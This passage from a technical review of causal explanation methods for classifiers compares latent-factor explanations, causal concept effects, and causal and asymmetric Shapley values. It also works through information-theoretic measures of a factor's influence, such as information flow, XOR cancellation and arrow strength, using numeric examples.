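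### Latent values encoded from real pictures

During training, α and β are uncorrelated because they are drawn independently from the prior. They can be correlated when they are encoded from real images, because the VAE's training objective does not force them to be independent across a dataset.

Suppose a model of the workshop pictures uses α for outline and β for colour. Drawing both from the prior, generating pictures and running the colour classifier on them gives an I(α;Y) of zero. Encoding the real pictures and comparing their values of α with the classifier's output gives 0.531 bits, provided the encoder recovers the outlines without error. The model and the classifier are the same in both cases, but the mutual information equals the information flow only in the first.

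The documentation for the software package CauTrigger describes a function that estimates the causal effect of α on a model's predicted output as a mutual information. The function uses either standard Gaussian priors or statistics of the variational posterior, the distribution that an encoder returns. Whether the estimate can be read as causal depends on how the program combines the values of α and β. Drawing them separately makes them independent, whichever distributions they come from, while taking both from the encoding of the same data point preserves any correlation they have in the data.

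A user working with encoded values can remove the correlation by shuffling. To simulate an independent copy of a variable, Janzing and colleagues randomly permute its observed values, which preserves how often each value occurs but breaks the variable's link with everything else. For latent factors, this would mean encoding a set of pictures, shuffling the values of α among them, decoding the results and running the classifier. Similarly, in one of their tests, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replace a single latent factor of each encoded picture with a random draw from the prior and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. Both procedures choose the new value at random, so a systematic change in the output is an effect of the factor. However, shuffling the outlines of the workshop pictures would make red squares as common as red circles, as drawing from the prior would.

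## The view that a causal explanation needs the causal structure of the data

Red squares are rare in the workshops but possible, while in other datasets shuffling produces impossible cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) points out that randomly replacing entries in census records can create a person whose marital status is "never married" but whose relationship entry is "husband". A user who wants to know how marital status affects a classifier's output therefore has to decide whether the relationship entry should change too. Running the classifier cannot answer this question, because it returns an output either way.

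Some researchers conclude that an explanation is causal only if it takes into account the causal structure of the data. They argue that changing one aspect of the data has no definite meaning until we know what else would change with it. A face that ages by thirty years usually gets grey hair as well as wrinkles, and people who get a raise usually save more. "The effect of income" could therefore mean the effect of changing only the income entered on a form, or the effect of a raise and everything that follows from it. These effects can differ greatly, and we can't tell by how much from the classifier alone.

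### Two features and three causal graphs

The bank's classifier uses only income. Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ their education, both standardised to mean zero and variance one, and suppose they are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. The score is f = x₁, and the bank approves everyone with a positive score. Applicants whose education is one standard deviation above the mean have an average score of 0.8. How far the average score would move if everyone's education were set to that level depends on the causal graph, and three graphs fit the data.

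- Education raises income: x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.6u, where u is independent standard Gaussian noise. Setting x₂ to 1 gives x₁ = 0.8 + 0.6u, so the average score rises from 0 to 0.8.
- Income pays for education: x₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6u. Setting x₂ deletes the arrow from x₁ to x₂ and leaves x₁ as it was, so the average score stays at 0.
- Parents' wealth, w, drives both: x₁ = √0.8·w + √0.2·u and x₂ = √0.8·w + √0.2·v, where w, u and v are independent. Setting x₂ deletes the arrow from w to x₂, and the average score again stays at 0.

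| Causal graph | Average score of people observed with x₂ = 1 | Average score after setting x₂ to 1 | Approval rate after setting x₂ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ → x₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 91% |
| x₁ → x₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| x₁ ← w → x₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 50% |

All three graphs produce the same joint distribution of income and education, so no one could identify the correct graph from the records, however many there were. The classifier is also the same in all three.

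This matters for latent-factor explanations because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make their factors independent. Income and education are correlated, so they cannot both be factors in such a model. One model that fits the data has a factor for education and another for the part of income that education does not predict. Setting its education factor to 1 raises the average score by 0.8. A second model has a factor for income and another for the part of education that income does not predict, which has no effect on the score. The first model behaves as if education caused income, and the second as if income caused education. With one causal factor, the second model does better on the training objective because income alone determines the bank's decision, and it would do better even if education raised income.

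### The effect of a labelled concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from a classifier that recognises bicycles. In its training images, the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to ignore cars, so editing them out of the images hardly changes its output. An explanation method that relies on correlation may still report cars as a reason for the label "bicycle". Goyal and colleagues therefore define the causal concept effect of a concept C, such as the presence of a car, on the classifier's output f(I) for an image I as

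E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

This is the average causal effect from the workshop example, applied to a concept that a person has named and labelled. Its value also depends on the process that turns concepts into images.

To test the measure, they generated pictures of a single bar and trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, and they varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation in the training pictures. Because they controlled the generating program, they could recolour every test bar without changing anything else and compute the effect of colour exactly. They compared the measure with two alternatives. The first is the difference in the classifier's average output between pictures with and without the concept. The second, TCAV, tests whether moving a network's internal activations in a direction associated with a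 concept raises the score for a class.

When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0.00, but the plain difference was 0.21 and TCAV gave 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the classifier did rely partly on colour, with a true effect of 0.58, but the plain difference and TCAV both gave 1.00. Goyal and colleagues also describe a network that learned to ignore colour even though 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. A skewed training set is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has learned to rely on the skewed feature.

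Nobody can change a concept exactly in an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues approximate the intervention with a VAE that takes the class label and the concept label as extra inputs. In one version, the decoder generates pairs of images from the same latent values with only the concept label changed. In the other, the encoder infers the latent values of a real image, and the decoder generates a counterpart with the opposite concept label. For the most skewed set of bars, the first version estimated the effect at 0.59 and the second at 0.30, roughly half the true effect. The results were similar for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. In the most skewed set of these, the true effect was 0.694, and the two versions estimated it at 0.651 and 0.345.

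Real photographs of celebrities had no true value to compare with, so they used StarGAN, an image-editing network that can change hair colour convincingly. They trained a classifier to tell women from men on photographs in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blonde hair. The estimated effect of blonde hair was 0.523 with StarGAN, and 0.585 and 0.513 with the two versions. The plain difference was 0.752.

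The method requires labels for the concept. It also assumes that hidden confounding does not seriously affect the labels and that the VAE separates the concept from everything else. Goyal and colleagues say that no statistical test can confirm that both assumptions hold, and they offer two checks that can only expose a failure. The first uses the class label itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect, and it gave 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 on coloured digits. The second uses a dummy concept assigned by coin toss, which should produce no effect, and it gave 0.003.

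Their measure only partly meets the demand for causal structure. It includes a model of how concepts produce images, but the intervention leaves all other concepts unchanged, including any that C would normally affect. They note that such an intervention may be impossible when two concepts exclude each other. In the bank example, the causal concept effect of education would be zero under all three graphs.

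*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing causal structure by combining the classifier and a map from concepts to images with a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. The framework uses the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that, given the concept and output actually observed, setting the concept to a new value would have produced a specified different output. If users know the causal graph but not the exact functions, the framework can return a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Its structure is close to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' chain from latent factors to image to output, except that a person supplies the concepts and the relations among them.

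### Shapley values with causal knowledge

Shapley values divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features' values could be revealed. Two methods add causal knowledge to this calculation. Frye and colleagues average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the rule that two equally informative features must receive equal credit, but it lets users include whatever parts of the causal order they know without needing a complete causal graph.

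They tried this on a network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before marital status, education, occupation and the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3% of the network's accuracy, because it helps predict several later features that the network uses.

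However, Frye and colleagues still average over the unrevealed features as they occur among people with the revealed values, which is observing instead of setting. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) replaces this step with an intervention and shows the difference with a two-feature example like the one above. For a bank applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, and so a score of 1, the causal Shapley values are 0.4 for education and 0.6 for income if education raises income. The 0.4 is the average of education's contribution when it is set first (0.8) and when income is already fixed (0). If income pays for education, or parents' wealth affects both, education gets 0 and income gets 1.

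Frye and colleagues' method gives education 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. With a common cause, neither feature comes first, and education gets 0.4. Heskes and colleagues call this kind of credit unrealistic, since setting education would not change income. Their own method avoids it by also requiring the user to say, for each group of features without a known order, whether the correlation comes from a common cause or from the features influencing one another. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for R and Python, describes the same two inputs, so the user only has to add a list of groups and a yes or no for each.

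Knowing the causal structure makes it possible to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and specified that season affects weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Shapley values that ignore the causal order attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values attributed them mostly to season, and causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal values because 13 °C is cool for October but warm for December, and people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. They acknowledge that only user studies could show whether practitioners find these explanations more helpful.

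The asymmetric values also have a technical weakness. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. Each feature gets a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. If the first feature is then declared to precede the second, with a causal link of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½ even though the data and the network are unchanged, while the causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

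### Explanations to act on

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) distinguishes explanations of a model's behaviour from explanations that guide action. Beckers considers measures of association appropriate for the first kind, but says the second kind requires a causal model of the system the classifier makes predictions about, because acting on one feature may change others.

His example is a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 reaches 200,000 and is refused. If savings stay at 25,000, the applicant needs an income of more than 100,000. But savings rise with income. At an income of 85,000 they would reach 28,000, which brings the total to exactly 225,000, so any income above 85,000 is enough. An explanation that leaves out the link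 between income and savings overstates the necessary raise by 15,000.

The lower figure can mislead too. An applicant who hears that 85,001 is enough might get the raise but then spend some of the savings, and the bank would refuse again. Beckers proposes that an explanation should also list the variables that nobody may interfere with for the explanation to remain true. In this case the advice would be to earn more than 85,000 and let the savings follow income as before.

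Beckers assumes complete knowledge of a deterministic causal model that agrees with the classifier on every observation, which he admits is hard to come by. This is far more than Heskes and colleagues require, but it lets him prove which distinctions are lost without it. Many methods for advising applicants assume that no input feature affects another. He shows that this assumption makes three definitions of a sufficient explanation equivalent, and also three definitions of what it means for an outcome to depend on a feature. The figures of 100,000 and 85,000 would then have to be equal. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' latent factors also have no arrows between them, so their method cannot express this difference.

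### Graphs learned from data

Frye and colleagues write that the full causal model behind a machine-learning dataset is rarely known, because these datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features. Some recent methods start from a causal graph anyway. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) extends a standard attribution method that adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. In its gene-regulation example, methods without a graph give the highest scores to the target genes most directly correlated with the output, while the method with the graph gives them to the transcription factors that regulate those genes. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) intervenes on individual arrows in the graph, aiming to credit each feature only with the influence that originates in it, whether that influence reaches the output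 directly or through other features.

When nobody knows the causal graph, an algorithm may be able to learn part of it. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) argues for this approach because measures of association do not show whether feature A causes feature B or the reverse. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the IDA algorithm to estimate the causal effects between features and includes them in the attribution.

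However, several graphs can fit the same records, as with the rain and the slippery pavement. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of purely observational data. Researchers add assumptions about the data to choose between such graphs, but Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the data at hand. In the bank example, a method that picks the wrong arrow would report an effect of 0.8 where the true effect is zero. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal knowledge cancels the benefit of their method, and ask for a domain expert to check that knowledge.

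The problem is harder for images because the variables themselves are hidden. Garg and colleagues write that learning hidden causal variables from a single homogeneous dataset is impossible without strong additional assumptions. They instead compare data from several settings in which some causal mechanisms differ and others stay the same. Images from a single source don't allow this comparison. Garg and colleagues apply their model to survey answers from different countries and interpret the inferred factors as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. Their results suggest that the first two influence the third.

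### Setting an input and changing the world

Someone can accept every calculation in this section and still hold that a cause is whatever changes the output when it is set. On this view, the 0.8 in the first graph describes how education affects income in the population, followed by a trivial step through the classifier. Changing only the education entry on the form has no effect under any of the three graphs. Heskes and colleagues attribute the argument behind this view to a 2020 paper by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who separate a model's inputs from the real-world features they record, so that setting one input changes no other. Heskes and colleagues decline to separate them because they want their explanations to include real-world relationships. The two groups disagree about which question to answer, and both answer their own question correctly.

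The reply works well for a form with separate entries but less well for latent factors, because what stays fixed when one factor changes depends on which other factors the model has learned. In the bank example, the effect of education is 0 if we hold income fixed, and 0.8 if we hold fixed only the part of income that education does not predict. A user can still find out exactly what a given factor does to the classifier, but a user who calls that factor "education" is also making a claim about the world.

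*Position* claims that causal models are both sufficient and necessary for explaining AI systems. Its sufficiency theorem does little to settle this dispute, because the paper defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model. Its classification of questions is more useful. Answering "Why are most successful applicants male?" requires a causal model of the world, while answering a question about a network's internal workings requires a causal model of the network. This supports the reply, since a user with the second kind of question does not need to know what causes what among applicants.

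Readers may mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists this as a separate type of error, in which an explanation correctly identifies what causes the model's output but wrongly implies that the same thing causes the outcome in reality. Bjøru and colleagues argue that people tend to understand explanations causally, so a faithful explanation can mislead as much as a false one if the reader assumes a different context from the one it was produced in.

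### Applicants, auditors and developers

An applicant who wants to know which action would change the decision needs to know both the classifier and the causal structure. Whether it is worth getting a degree depends on whether education raises income, which the applicant cannot learn from the bank's program. The applicant also needs to know how the classifier decides. Beckers imagines that customers with savings of more than 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box, so that every box holder qualifies for a loan and a classifier might learn to approve them all. He calls it absurd to recommend renting a box, and it is absurd if the bank decides by its formula. But if the bank lets that classifier decide, renting a box would work, because the classifier is then part of the world in which the applicant acts.

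An auditor may ask whether a classifier treats men and women with otherwise identical records differently. This is a question about the classifier, and the auditor can answer it by changing the sex entry. The auditor may also ask whether sex affects decisions through other features, and whether such an effect is acceptable. Answering that requires a causal graph and a judgement about fairness. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with simulated university admissions. In one dataset, the university admits 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women apply to the more competitive department. In another, men also benefit from unrecorded referrals, and the rates are 64% and 36%. When department is placed before gender in the order, the asymmetric Shapley value of gender is close to zero for the classifier trained on the first dataset and clearly above zero for the one trained on the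 second.

An auditor could have found the same thing by swapping the gender entry and keeping the department and test score fixed, since gender is one of the inputs. The auditor needs the graph to decide that department is a consequence of gender, and must then judge whether the department's influence is acceptable. The graph would matter more if the university removed gender from the inputs, because the auditor would have no gender entry to swap, but gender could still affect the result through other entries.

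Beckers adds a case in which an auditor who knows the causal graph can still go wrong by looking only for changes in the outcome. One manager rejects every religious candidate and another rejects every candidate who is not religious. Nobody gets the job, so changing a candidate's religion never changes the result, although religion is the reason for every rejection. Religion still counts as a cause under Beckers's definition, which takes each manager's decision into account separately.

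A developer looking for faults usually needs the answer about the classifier. In the bar pictures, the effect of 0.58 shows that the network relies partly on colour, whatever the reason red bars were mostly horizontal. The developer can recolour the training bars and retrain the network without knowing that reason. But to predict how the existing network would perform on pictures from another source, the developer would need to know whether colour and orientation are correlated there too.

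## Which measure of influence to use

An auditor who decides to intervene on a classifier's input still needs a measure of how much the output changes. Researchers have proposed many, and they can give different values for the same factor and classifier. The most harmful differences are over whether the influence is zero, because a user who reads that a factor has no influence will probably stop examining it. A measure should therefore not return zero when setting the factor changes the output. All the common measures fail this requirement in some cases, but the cases differ from one measure to another.

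### Averages and variances

The average causal effect compares the average output Y under two settings of a factor α. A variance decomposition, the core of analysis of variance (ANOVA), uses all of the factor's values. It groups the cases by the value of α, computes the average of Y in each group, and attributes to α the part of the variance of Y that comes from differences between these averages. Suppose α takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and Y is 0 when α is 0 and 1 otherwise. Comparing −1 with 1 gives an average causal effect of zero, but the variance decomposition attributes all of the variance to α.

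O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject both measures because they want one that captures every functional dependence, and these two reflect only some features of the output's distribution. Suppose a classifier has three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and α is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is always class 1 when α is 0, and is class 0 or class 2 with equal probability when α is 1. The average output is 1 either way, so both measures return zero. The information flow is 1 bit, because knowing α cuts the uncertainty about Y from 1.5 bits to an average of 0.5. The zero also depends on how the classes are numbered, which is arbitrary for classes such as T-shirts, dresses and coats. If classes 0 and 1 swap numbers, the two averages become 0 and 1.5, and the measures are no longer zero.

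The objection to the variance decomposition doesn't apply when there are only two classes. A single probability then fixes the whole distribution of Y, so any change in the distribution changes the average. If the factors are independent, the variance of the group averages is zero exactly when the information flow is zero. With more classes, a user could apply the variance decomposition to the probability of each class separately and miss nothing that information flow detects. Information flow has the advantage of handling all the classes at once, without assigning numbers to them.

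### A factor whose effect cancels out

Like the other two measures, information flow fails when a factor's effects cancel. Let α and β be fair coins and let Y = α XOR β, so Y is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The classifier that accepts only red circles and blue squares has this form. Y is 1 half the time whichever value α takes, so the average causal effect, the explained variance, I(α;Y) and I(α→Y) are all zero. Yet flipping α always flips Y, and I(α;Y | β) is 1 bit.

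Janzing and colleagues use XOR to rule out the average causal effect and ANOVA as measures of causal strength. The same reasoning rules out information flow unless β is held fixed. Otherwise, information flow detects every change in the distribution of Y that remains after averaging over β, but the averaging can erase a dependence completely, so the claim that information flow captures all functional dependence needs qualifying.

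Ay and Polani's theory includes this qualification. They call Y causally independent of α, "imposing" a set of other variables, if setting α doesn't change the distribution of Y, whatever values an intervention gives those other variables. In the XOR case, Y is causally independent of α when nothing is imposed, and completely dependent on α when β is imposed. They also prove that a zero flow guarantees causal independence only if every combination of values of the imposed variables has a positive probability. The flow is an average, so a combination that never occurs doesn't affect it.

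The flow from α to Y is exactly zero only if β is perfectly balanced. If β is heads 60% of the time, the flow rises to 0.029 bits, or 0.02 nats. This is still tiny for a factor that reverses every decision, and it is about as large as the upward error from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' sampling procedure with 25 draws of β.

The problem is less serious for factors that a model learns than for factors fixed in advance. Suppose all four combinations of colour and outline are equally common. A generative map could assign colour to α and outline to β, which gives a causal objective C of zero. A flexible map could instead let α determine whether the picture is one of the accepted combinations and let β determine its colour. Independent draws of α and β would still produce all four kinds of picture equally often, but α alone would determine the output, so C would be 1 bit. Training would therefore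 favour the second map. The conditional measure I(α;Y | β) is 1 bit for both maps, so it would not favour either. Averaging over β therefore helps in a search for a factor that can change the output on its own, although it is a fault in a measure of a given factor's influence.

If the map is too simple for this rearrangement, the procedure for choosing the number of causal factors can fail. It adds them one at a time and stops when C no longer rises. With XOR, the first coin alone would not raise C, so the procedure could stop before adding the second, even though both coins together would raise C to 1 bit.

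Examining a finished model's factors one by one carries the same danger, because a factor with almost no information flow to the output might still matter in combination with another. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues report the flow from each latent factor to the output for the clothing classifier. Their second test replaces one factor of each encoded picture with a random draw and measures the loss of accuracy. It would reveal a factor that matters only in combination, because it leaves the picture's other factors unchanged. In the XOR case, the replacement would change the output half the time. The two tests agree for the clothing classifier, which is better evidence than either would be alone.

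### Two coins that must both be heads

XOR is an extreme case. A classifier more often requires several conditions at once, and each factor then has some influence on its own and more in combination with the others. Let α₁ and α₂ be fair coins, and let Y be 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If α₁ is tails, Y is 0, and if α₁ is heads, Y depends on a fair toss. Knowing α₁ therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y, and I(α₁;Y) is 0.311 bits. Knowing α₂ as well removes the remaining 0.5 bits, so the two coins together provide all 0.811 bits.

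These numbers make it easier to compare the four versions of the causal objective that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe. Each version either treats the causal factors jointly or averages their separate influences, which they call "independent", and either averages over the remaining factors or conditions on them. The last column of the table gives the values when both coins are causal factors and β has no effect on Y.

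| Version | Definition | Value for the two coins |
|---|---|---|
| C, joint and unconditional | I(α;Y) | 0.811 bits |
| C_iu, independent and unconditional | average of I(αᵢ;Y) | 0.311 bits |
| C_ic, independent and conditional | average of I(αᵢ;Y given all other factors) | 0.5 bits |
| C_jc, joint and conditional | I(α;Y given β) | 0.811 bits |

Their Proposition 4 relates the four versions to one another. In part (a), C equals C_iu plus the average information that the other causal factors add once αᵢ is known. For the coins, this is 0.811 = 0.311 + 0.5. In part (b), C_jc equals C_ic plus the average information that the other causal factors provide without αᵢ, which for the coins is 0.811 = 0.5 + 0.311. Both equations follow from the rules of mutual information and hold for any distribution.

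Parts (c) and (d) also require the latent factors to be independent. In part (d), C_ic exceeds C_iu by the average mutual information between αᵢ and all the other factors, given Y. For the coins, C_ic is 0.5, the sum of C_iu (0.311) and this mutual information (0.189). The coins are independent, but they share information once Y is known. If Y is 0, three combinations remain possible, and if one coin is heads, the other must be tails. Statisticians call this "explaining away" or Berkson's paradox. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate it with paintings at an auction, where beauty and historical value are independent but both affect whether a painting sells. If a sold painting has no historical value, it is more likely to be beautiful.

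Part (c) makes the corresponding comparison for the joint versions, but its statement and proof appear to use different measures. The statement reads C_ic = C + I(α;β | Y), while the proof starts from I(Y;α | β), which is C_jc. The coin example shows that C_jc is correct. With both coins in α and an irrelevant β, the last term is zero, so the statement would imply that 0.5 equals 0.811. With C_jc on the left, both sides are 0.811. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assign this term to the joint case in their discussion. The difference disappears when there is only one causal factor, because C_ic and C_jc are then the same quantity, but it would matter for the clothing classifier, which has two.

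If one coin is the only causal factor and the other is β, C is 0.311 bits and C_jc is 0.5 bits. Explaining away accounts for the 0.189-bit difference. For XOR, C is zero and C_jc is 1 bit, so all the conditional influence comes from explaining away.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues regard all four versions as causal and choose C partly because of this term. A conditional objective rewards factors that interact within each class of output, as beauty and historical value do among sold paintings. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not expect learned factors to correspond to meaningful features like these, so they do not necessarily want to encourage interaction within classes. They do like that a joint objective rewards interactions among the causal factors, although they think factors with separate influences might be easier to visualise. XOR supports the joint choice because, when both coins are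 causal factors, C is 1 bit and C_iu is zero.

### Cutting an arrow

Another way to test a variable's influence, besides setting it, is to cut an arrow in the causal graph. To measure the strength of the arrow from α to Y, Janzing and colleagues cut it by replacing Y's input from α with random values that follow α's usual distribution but are independent of everything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of all the variables before the cut and the distribution after it. For XOR with independent coins, the strength is 1 bit.

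They also list postulates that they consider natural for causal strength, and show that their measure satisfies them all. Besides the one that equates the strength of a single arrow with mutual information, these are, in plain words:

- P0: If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still be compatible with the data. Deleting the arrow from α to Y in the XOR case would imply that α says nothing about Y once β is known, which is false.
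- P2: The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs. It makes no difference what produced the causes or what Y goes on to affect.
- P3: The strength of the arrow from α to Y is at least the mutual information between them given Y's other direct causes, because only this arrow can produce that dependence.
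- P4: If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in the set.

When the factors are independent, I(α;Y | β) equals the arrow strength and meets all of these requirements. On XOR, C is zero, which violates P0 because the arrow is indispensable, and P3 because the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

The converse of P4 does not hold, so arrow strength can also miss influence when arrows are measured one at a time. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that copies one bit onto several channels and a receiver that takes the majority value. With three channels, cutting any one arrow into the receiver changes nothing because the other two still form a majority. Each arrow has a strength of zero, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Likewise, if a classifier took the majority of three features that always agree in the data, measuring each arrow separately would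 suggest that it used none of them.

Arrow strength also does not fit the latent-factor graph directly, because α affects Y only through the picture X and no arrow joins α to Y. Information flow can measure this indirect influence. But imposing X as well blocks the only path from α to Y, so the measured flow is zero however strongly α affects the classifier. Only factors that do not lie between α and Y should therefore be imposed.

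### Correlated causes

Conditioning on β, imposing β and cutting the arrow give the same value when the latent factors are independent. The values can differ when the factors are correlated, as the latent values of encoded pictures often are. The table compares the measures on four cases in which α and β are each a fair coin.

| Measure of α's influence on Y | XOR, independent coins | Both heads, independent coins | XOR, α copies β | Y copies β, and α matches β 90% of the time |
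|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can setting α change Y? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of Y's group averages | 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.16 |
| I(α;Y) | 0 | 0.311 bits | 0 | 0.531 bits |
| I(α;Y given β) | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 0.311 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, imposing β | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Arrow strength | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

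In the last column, α is like outline in the workshop pictures, because mutual information and the variance of the group averages wrongly indicate that it has an influence. In the third column, α does influence Y, since setting α and leaving β alone makes Y equal 1 half the time. This influence is harder to detect because α otherwise always equals β, so Y is always 0. Only arrow strength detects it. Conditional mutual information doesn't, because knowing β leaves no uncertainty about α, and setting β doesn't help because α copies whatever value β is given.

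If β copied α instead, the flow with β imposed would be 1 bit, even though the joint distribution of the coins and the output would be the same and Y would respond to the coins in the same way. The measure therefore depends on which cause influences the other, so P2 excludes it. This is not a serious problem for an ordinary generative map, in which neither α nor β copies the other.

However, imposing β introduces combinations that never occur in the data. Ay and Polani give an example that can be restated with pictures. Suppose a collection contains only red circles and blue squares, in equal numbers. One classifier classifies by colour. Another gives the same answers on every picture in the collection but chooses at random when colour and outline conflict. With outline imposed, the information flow from colour is 1 bit for the first classifier and 0.31 bits for the second. The two differ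 only on pictures outside the collection, such as red squares. The data-fidelity term D was meant to settle whether a user should care about those pictures.

### Factual and potential influence

Mutual information and information flow also weight each value of a factor by how often it occurs. Suppose one photograph in a hundred has a watermark, and a classifier outputs 1 when it finds the watermark and 0 otherwise. The watermark determines the output, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits because the output is nearly always 0. Janzing and colleagues call what these two measures quantify "factual influence".

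Potential influence is the most that a factor could transmit if someone were free to choose how often it took each value. In information theory, this maximum is the channel capacity, which is 1 bit for the watermark. Janzing and colleagues prefer factual influence because it better reflects the changes that usually happen, and because sparse data make the effect of a rare value hard to estimate. The second reason matters less when the tester can run the classifier at will. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger has good reason to prefer potential influence, since someone who knows about the trigger can use it as often as they like.

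The causal objective measures factual influence within the generative model, where α follows a standard Gaussian. An effect that appears only when α exceeds 3 would occur in about one draw in 740, so it would hardly change C. Using capacity instead would give such values more weight, but the generative map is trained on few examples of them, so the pictures it produces there are the least reliable. Capacity also misses effects that cancel out. If β is a fair coin, the XOR of α and β is 1 half the time no matter how α is chosen.

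### Measures proposed since 2020

Several researchers have since proposed measures of somewhat different quantities. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) consider three trains, where a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. If B merely waited for A, they argue, B contributed nothing of its own to C's delay, even though making B leave on time would have reduced that delay. They therefore write the outcome as a function of the random input at each variable, and measure how much knowing each input reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. The reduction depends on which other inputs are already known, so they average it over all the orders in which the inputs could become known, as Shapley values do.

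For XOR with independent coins, each coin reduces the uncertainty by 0 bits if it comes first and by 1 bit if it comes second, so each receives half a bit. For the classifier that requires two heads, each coin receives the average of 0.311 and 0.5, or about 0.406 bits. In both cases, the shares add up to the total uncertainty about Y. The measure is attractive for latent factors, which inherit nothing from each other, because it includes factors that act only in combination and doesn't count the same information twice. However, a variable that inherits everything still receives zero, so if g adds no randomness, the picture receives zero even though changing it changes the output.

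Computing the measure requires knowing the functions that connect the variables, and data alone may not reveal them. In the XOR case, α and Y are statistically independent, so a model in which Y ignores α would fit their joint distribution equally well. Janzing and colleagues defend this requirement with the example of an encrypted message. Someone without the key finds no connection between the message and its encrypted form, but the message still contributed to the encrypted form. The requirement matters less for latent-factor explanations, since g and f are programs that the user can run.

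Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, revises the treatment of correlated inputs without using the do-operator. He groups together the values of an input that the mechanism cannot distinguish, whatever the other input is, and then measures information about the groups instead of the individual values. The colour classifier cannot distinguish circles from squares, so both outlines fall into one group and the flow from outline to output is zero instead of 0.531 bits. The flow from colour, which is counted second, is the full 1 bit, and the two flows still add up to the information the inputs provide together.

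The revised measure works well when a classifier ignores a feature completely, but neural networks seldom do. Suppose the colour classifier gives red circles a 99% probability of "red" and red squares 98%. Its output now differs by outline, so the outlines fall into separate groups, and the flow from outline jumps from zero to about 0.51 bits. Cancellation also remains a problem. When the output is the XOR of two independent coins, the measure assigns 0 bits to whichever coin comes first and 1 bit to the other.

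Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) study a measure of control called causal information gain in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sets α, with a chosen probability for each setting. Causal information gain is the original entropy of Y minus this causal entropy. It compares the interventions with the undisturbed system, whereas information flow compares them with one another. If α is independent of β and the settings follow α's usual distribution, the gain equals C. If α copies β and Y is their XOR, the gain is −1 bit, because Y was certain before the intervention and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 afterwards.

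The gain can be zero even when a factor has a large effect. Suppose α is always low in the data and Y is 1 in 10% of cases. If setting α high raises that share to 90%, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits both before and after, so the gain is zero although most outputs have changed. That result is sensible for a user who wants to make an outcome more predictable, but wrong for one who wants to know whether the factor affects the classifier.

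Simoes and colleagues also show that, unlike mutual information, the gain can grow along a causal chain. A version of their example uses pictures of coloured shapes. Half the pictures are blue circles, a quarter are red circles and a quarter are red squares. Always setting the colour to red reduces the uncertainty about which kind of picture appears from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, a gain of 0.5 bits. It reduces the uncertainty about the colour classifier's output from 1 bit to zero, a gain of 1 bit. By this measure, the colour factor has more control over the classifier's output than over the picture that produces it.

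## What the causal objective does in controlled test cases

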